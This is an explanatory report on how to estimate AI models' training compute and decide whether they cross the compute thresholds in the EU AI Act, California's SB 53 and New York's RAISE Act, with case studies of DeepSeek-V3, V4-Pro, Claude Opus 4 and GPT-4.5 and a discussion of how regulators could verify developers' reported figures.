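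Distillation doesn't remove the need for computing power. Guyot (2026), in *Privée de puces NVIDIA, la Chine fait travailler ChatGPT et Claude*, says it cuts some costs but leaves the chip shortage in place. Anthropic, which has an incentive to stress how much distillation helps its competitors, agrees that doing it at scale requires advanced chips. Just Security, which argues for sanctions, concedes that outsiders can hardly measure how much a given distillation campaign improved a model.

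Recent efforts to stop distillation may allow a better measurement. In the April memo, White House science adviser Michael Kratsios argued that the abilities of distilled models may not hold up as detection improves, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). In October, Anthropic reported that new safeguards had cut the data distillers could collect by 90–99% and the reasoning tokens they could extract by a factor of 10 to 100, according to EconoTimes. If distillation is the core of these companies' work, the models they train from late 2026 onward should fall further behind. If the models keep pace, that would count against the claim, but not decisively, because the companies still have the data they collected earlier, they may get answers from other providers, and Anthropic can only measure the traffic it recognizes.

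## Deciding whether a model crossed a compute threshold

Some laws put extra duties on developers whose models took more than a threshold amount of compute to train. The European Union's AI Act sets this threshold at 10²⁵ FLOP, and California and New York set it at 10²⁶. An estimate accurate to within a factor of three is enough to classify a model far from a threshold, but not one close to it. The laws also define training compute differently, so a model's total can differ from one law to another.

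### What the laws count

Under the EU's AI Act, a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP is presumed to be among the most capable, and its developer has to assess and reduce any large-scale risks it poses. *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (European Commission, 2025) explains how to count this compute. As a general rule, all compute that contributes to the model's capabilities counts. The Commission bases its enforcement on these guidelines, but only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act with final authority.

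California's SB 53 covers "frontier models", general-purpose models that took more than 10²⁶ operations to train. This total includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification, according to the law firm Orrick's summary, *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025).

| | European Commission | California | Epoch AI's main figure |
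|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | Counted | Counted | Counted |
| Post-training | Counted | Counted | Fine-tuning recorded separately |
| Pre-training of a reused base model | Counted | Counted | Counted |
| Generating private synthetic data | Counted, including discarded text | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |
| Training a teacher model | Not counted | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |
| Failed experiments and evaluations | Not counted | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |

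Post-training used to take so little compute that Epoch AI's figure was close to the legal total, but for a recent reasoning model the figure could be far too low.

**Synthetic data.** If a developer generates 100 samples and trains on the best ten, the Commission counts the compute used to generate all 100. Suppose the generating model and the new model each have N parameters. For each token the developer keeps, generation takes 20N operations, including those spent on discarded samples, and training takes 6N. An estimate that ignores generation therefore misses 77% of the compute spent on that data. Industry lobbyists objected to this rule, arguing that developers seldom use a whole synthetic dataset. The Commission doesn't count the compute used to generate publicly accessible data, because developers may not be able to tell it apart from other public text.

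**Teacher models.** The Commission excludes the compute used to train a teacher model but includes the compute used to generate its answers, if those answers are private. For example, the exchanges Anthropic counted between Alibaba and Claude might amount to 1.5 trillion tokens. If a model with 400 billion active parameters generated them, that took 1.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP, or 12% of the European threshold.

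Lawyers have read the guidelines differently on this point. Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025) counts the original model's compute toward both distilled and quantized versions. This is correct for a quantized model, which is the same model stored in fewer bits. For a distilled model, it conflicts with the exclusion for teacher models, unless the Commission regards the smaller model as a later stage of the larger one. The Commission might do so, because the guidelines treat everything a developer does to a model after the large pre-training run as part of that model's lifecycle.

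**Reused base models.** A company that modifies someone else's model generally takes on the developer's duties in Europe if the modification uses more than a third as much compute as training the original did. If the company can't find out or estimate the original figure and the original is in the systemic-risk class, the cutoff is a third of 10²⁵ FLOP, or 3.3 × 10²⁴, according to Slaughter and May's *Long awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline*.

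Cursor says its own training of Composer 2 took three times as much compute as the Kimi base, which is well over the one-third mark. The base's compute counts too, so Composer 2 would exceed 10²⁵ FLOP if the base took more than 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP. DeepSeek-V3 took more than that.

California's law also limits the term "frontier developer" to someone who has used, or intends to use, enough computing to pass the threshold, according to the text reproduced by Counsel Stack. On that wording, a company that lightly fine-tunes another company's frontier model isn't a frontier developer, even though the resulting model counts as a frontier model.

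**New York.** The version of the state's RAISE Act that the governor signed in March 2026 takes effect on January 1, 2027. It covers developers of foundation models and, like California's law, defines a frontier model by its training compute, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The amended law closely follows California's in many respects, according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026), so it probably treats post-training and reused base models the same way.

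An earlier version of the New York bill covered any model that a developer had distilled from a frontier model at a compute cost of more than $5 million. DeepSeek-V3's $5.576 million exceeded that threshold, but the bill would have covered it only if its teacher had taken more than 10²⁶ FLOP and cost over $100 million to train. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4o, the most plausible teacher, took 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

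### How accurate a developer has to be

The Commission lets developers count training operations from the model's design or calculate them from the number of chips, how long they ran and their utilization. Either way, developers must believe the result is accurate to within 30% and document their assumptions. An 8-bit operation counts the same as a 32-bit one, and operations repeated to save memory don't count.

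A developer has to estimate the total training compute before starting the large pre-training run. If the model will exceed 10²⁵ FLOP, the developer has two weeks to notify the Commission, giving the estimate to two significant figures and explaining how it was calculated. If the estimate is below the threshold, the developer has to keep monitoring its compute use. With a 30% margin of error, a developer that reports 7.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP in good faith could have used 10²⁵.

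It isn't easy to estimate training compute to within 30% from chip-hours. The guidelines also set a lower threshold, 10²³ FLOP, which helps decide whether a model is general-purpose. To support it, the Commission calculates the compute of a one-billion-parameter model that took 370,000 H100-hours, and gets 6.5 × 10²³ FLOP by assuming 50% utilization. By the 6ND rule, a model of that size would need 108 trillion training tokens to use that much compute, three times what Alibaba reported for Qwen3. The assumed utilization is probably much too high. Meta's chip-hours for Llama 3.1 8B implied only 14%, which would reduce the Commission's result to 1.8 × 10²³ FLOP.

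If a model crosses the threshold, its developer can still contest the model's status by using evidence such as test results to argue that it isn't among the most advanced. The developer has to prove its case and must comply while the Commission decides. The Commission doesn't accept the argument that safety measures have removed the risk.

### Putting a probability on the answer

Epoch AI grades its estimates for each model as "confident" (within a factor of 3), "likely" (within a factor of 10) or "speculative" (within a factor of about 31), where each range is a 90% interval. A model is graded "confident" if its developer reported the main figures, or if the only guess was an ordinary one such as utilization. "Speculative" is for estimates built almost entirely on plausible ranges for unreported quantities. Each model has one grade, set by the least certain of its compute, parameter count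 and data size, so the compute figure may be more accurate than the grade implies.

An analyst making a new estimate has to combine the errors in its inputs. When the inputs are multiplied together and their errors are independent, the combined error factor k is:

log k = √((log k₁)² + (log k₂)² + …)

Suppose an analyst knows a closed model's total size to within a factor of 3.2, its training tokens to within a factor of 3 and the share of its parameters that are active to within a factor of 4. The combined error is a factor of 8.3, close to Epoch AI's middle grade. Multiplying the three factors gives 38, which greatly overstates the error because the three inputs are unlikely to all be wrong in the same direction.

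The formula understates the error if the inputs share a source. The reported size of GPT-4's cluster and the length of its training run both came from SemiAnalysis, so if one is wrong, the other may be too. The formula also leaves out mistakes of definition, such as using a figure that excludes post-training.

To turn the error into a probability, an analyst can assume that the logarithm of the true compute follows a bell curve around the estimate:

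z = 1.645 × log(threshold ÷ estimate) ÷ log k

The chance that the model exceeded the threshold is the share of a standard bell curve above z. The table uses a factor of 3 for models whose size and data the developer reported, and 31 for estimates that Epoch AI calls speculative.

| Model | Estimate (FLOP) | Error factor | Threshold | Chance of being over |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 3.3 × 10²⁴ | 3 | 10²⁵ | 5% |
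| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 9.7 × 10²⁴ | 3 | 10²⁵ | 48% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 3.8 × 10²⁵ | 3 | 10²⁵ | 98% |
| GPT-4 | 2.1 × 10²⁵ | 31 | 10²⁵ | 64% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 1.5 × 10²⁶ | 31 | 10²⁶ | 58% |

How confident someone needs to be that a model crossed the threshold depends on what they plan to do. A regulator might reasonably ask a developer for its records if there is a 20% chance that the model crossed it, but would need a much higher chance to impose a fine.

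### DeepSeek-V3 and V4-Pro

Three times V3's estimate is 9.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP, 1% below the European threshold. A fuller count that includes attention, training on longer sequences, and the extra module that predicts a token further ahead brings V3's total to about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Three times that is 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which is above the threshold.

But a factor of three is too wide a margin for the fuller count. That margin has to cover every model in Epoch AI's top grade, including some whose utilization analysts had to guess. V3's exact size is public, and DeepSeek reported the number of tokens. With the Commission's 30% margin, the upper end is 5.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP, about half the threshold. Including R1, which DeepSeek built on V3, would add at most 2 × 10²³ FLOP, even if all of R1's reported GPU-hours ran at V3's pre-training speed. If DeepSeek's token count is right, V3 is clearly below the threshold.

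Using V3's total parameter count would reverse that conclusion and put the model at six times the threshold. This mistake is easy to make because the 6ND formula in the guidelines uses the *total* number of parameters and is given only for models that use all of them on every token.

V4-Pro is much closer to the threshold. By the 6ND rule, its pre-training falls only 3% short of 10²⁵ FLOP. Attention alone added 13% to V3's count. V4's attention may use less compute, but post-training and long sequences also add operations, so V4-Pro probably crossed the threshold.

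How far V4 exceeded the threshold depends on details of the definition. The exclusion for teacher models seems to leave out the training of the specialist models that DeepSeek distilled into V4. The guidelines don't mention restarts like those in V4's pre-training, but the abandoned steps contributed nothing to the final model, so they probably don't count.

### Closed models near a line

For closed models, the range of plausible values often straddles a threshold. Epoch AI thinks Anthropic probably trained Claude Opus 4 with between 5 × 10²⁵ and 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP. That range is clearly above the European threshold, but California's threshold falls in the middle of it. Epoch's estimate of 1.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP suggests the model is slightly more likely than not to be over California's threshold, and a stronger conclusion is hard to defend.

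Epoch AI's two estimates of GPT-4.5's training compute, 6.4 × 10²⁵ and 2.1 × 10²⁶ FLOP, fall on opposite sides of California's threshold. The lower estimate is inferred from test scores and is probably too low, because GPT-4.5 probably scored poorly for the compute it used. The model was therefore more likely above the threshold than below it, but the cluster evidence that it was above depends on Epoch AI having identified the right data center.

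Whether Inflection-2.5 counts as crossing the European threshold depends on one judgment. Inflection's comparison with GPT-4 implies 8.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which is below the threshold, but Epoch AI raised the estimate to match Inflection-2's and so lists the model as at or above the threshold. If Inflection simply trained the newer model more efficiently, Inflection-2.5 doesn't belong on that list.

Epoch AI's mid-2025 list has 33 models estimated at 10²⁵ FLOP or more. Epoch AI named another 22 that it thought were below that threshold but couldn't confidently rule out. The list counted variants of the same base model once, so a regulator that counted each release separately would have more cases to decide.

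Analysts have disagreed about whether any model had passed 10²⁶ FLOP. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* describes that threshold as several orders of magnitude above current training runs. But Epoch AI had already estimated that xAI's Grok-3, released in February 2025, used 4.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP, based on training time, available hardware and public statements by the company and Elon Musk. Grok-3 would exceed the threshold even if that estimate were three times too high. Llama 3.1 405B, at 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, is below the threshold by less than a factor of three.

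As training runs grow, the most capable models become easier to classify under the European rule. A model estimated at 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP is above the 10²⁵ threshold even if the estimate is 40 times too high, so the doubtful cases are increasingly mid-sized models. In *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test for EU's AI*, Bertuzzi (2026) reported in April that tens of models would soon pass the threshold, and that the Commission hadn't committed to changing it despite calls from experts and EU governments. Raising the threshold would make the leading closed models the difficult cases again, because outsiders know least about them.

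### When a developer wants to mislead

A developer can understate a model's training tokens and GPU-hours by the same factor, and the published figures will still be consistent with each other. Suppose DeepSeek had trained V3 with 10²⁵ FLOP. At 250 billion operations per token, it would have needed 40 trillion tokens, 2.7 times the number it reported, and about 7.2 million GPU-hours at its reported speed. Dividing both by 2.7 would give the figures in its report.

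Forty trillion tokens isn't absurd either, since Alibaba reported 36 trillion for Qwen3. There is no evidence that DeepSeek deliberately misreported its figures. It also had little legal reason to, because it released V3 before the European duties applied and has until August 2027 to comply for such models. But the 5% in the table doesn't account for deliberate misreporting, so an analyst has to judge that risk separately.

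Developers can also legally keep a total down. A developer could train a teacher with 10²⁶ FLOP, never release it, and distill it into a student that takes 9 × 10²⁴. The student's European total would exclude the teacher's training but include the compute used to generate the teacher's private answers. A developer could also exclude the compute used to generate synthetic data by publishing the data.

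The law might still apply to a teacher model that a company keeps private. Andrš (2026) warns in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* that the AI Act may cover models that are never released. The Commission's guidelines include models used in internal processes that are essential for providing a product or service to others. Whether producing training data for a commercial model counts as such a process is open to argument. In California, a developer is covered once it trains or starts to train a frontier model, whether or not it releases the model.

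Test scores can't reliably show that a model was trained with more compute than reported. A model that scores higher than expected for its reported compute may have been distilled from a stronger one, so a high score doesn't establish a minimum amount of training compute.

The European Commission can fine a developer for giving a false compute count, up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. If a developer fails to notify the Commission about a model, the Commission can place the model in the systemic-risk class itself. It can also withdraw an exemption that it granted on the basis of misleading information. An employee may be more likely than an outside analyst to reveal a false count, and the EU's AI Office has set up a reporting tool for whistleblowers, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

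### Where later evidence has tested estimates

Epoch AI's test of its benchmark method also checks whether the method can tell which side of a compute threshold a model is on. Two of the seven estimates were on the wrong side of 10²⁵ FLOP. They put Qwen2.5 72B and Llama 3 70B above the threshold when both were below it. Seven cases are too few to give an error rate, but they suggest caution about any model placed just over the threshold by its benchmark scores alone.

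Disclosures made after an outside estimate are rarer. DeepSeek's later paper on R1 showed that Epoch AI had overestimated the operations used in R1's reinforcement learning, probably by a factor of dozens. The error would not have changed the threshold decision, because adding Epoch AI's figure of 6 × 10²³ FLOP to V3's total still puts R1 at less than half of 10²⁵ FLOP.

Anthropic's statement that most of its models used no more than 10²⁶ FLOP, including post-training, is a weaker test. Epoch AI's estimate for Claude Opus 4 is higher than that, but Opus 4 could be an exception. Still, if Anthropic trained many later and better models within 10²⁶ FLOP, Opus 4 is somewhat less likely to have needed more.

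Forecasts of how many models will cross a threshold are also hard to check. In May 2025, Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* projected about 30 notable models above 10²⁶ FLOP by the start of 2027, with 10 in its conservative scenario and 80 in its aggressive one. That date is weeks away, but developers have published too little for anyone to count them.

These tests mostly involve developers that chose to disclose their compute, so they provide little evidence about how accurate estimates are for a developer that has a reason to hide it.

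### Records that would settle a doubtful case

A regulator's most useful evidence would be the developer's own logs of which chips ran which job and when. The regulator would need records for every chip the developer could use, so that it could account for all the chip-hours. With logs for only the reported training run, it could miss a second run that the developer left out.

DeepSeek's reported training run for V3 would have taken 57 days on 2,048 H800s. SemiAnalysis thought the company had access to about 10,000 H800s, which could supply 13.7 million GPU-hours in that time. That is well above the 7.2 million needed to reach 10²⁵ FLOP, so the number of chips alone can't rule out that DeepSeek crossed the threshold. Complete logs of what the other 8,000 chips were doing could rule it out.

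Inspecting the data center would be a check that doesn't rely on the developer's software. Inspectors could count the chips and compare the logs with electricity meters. V3's reported chip-hours would have used about 4 million kilowatt-hours, compared with more than 10 million for a run of 10²⁵ FLOP. The difference would be obvious at a site used only for that run, but at a shared site inspectors would also need to know what the other chips were running. A developer could also have rented computing elsewhere, but the rental would show up in invoices and cloud providers' records.

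Saved checkpoints could link the logs to the released model. An inspector could take two consecutive checkpoints, repeat the training between them on the recorded data and check whether the result closely matched the second checkpoint. Repeating this for a few randomly chosen stretches would make it hard for the developer to invent a shorter training history. These checks would take a small fraction of the original compute, but the developer would have to give the inspector access to its code and data.

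The AI Office can already demand documents and run its own evaluations of models. Its enforcement powers began on August 2, 2026, and it sent developers its first formal requests for information on August 24, according to Mätzler. *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs’* (Martino Lena, 2026) reports that Hungary has proposed going further by placing EU safety teams inside leading AI companies. Martino Lena argues that access is only a first step, because regulators still depend partly on the companies' own criteria. The same problem applies to compute, because even with complete logs, DeepSeek and the AI Office could disagree about whether to count the compute used for V4-Pro's specialists and restarts. V4-Pro is close enough to the threshold that the answer could decide its status.
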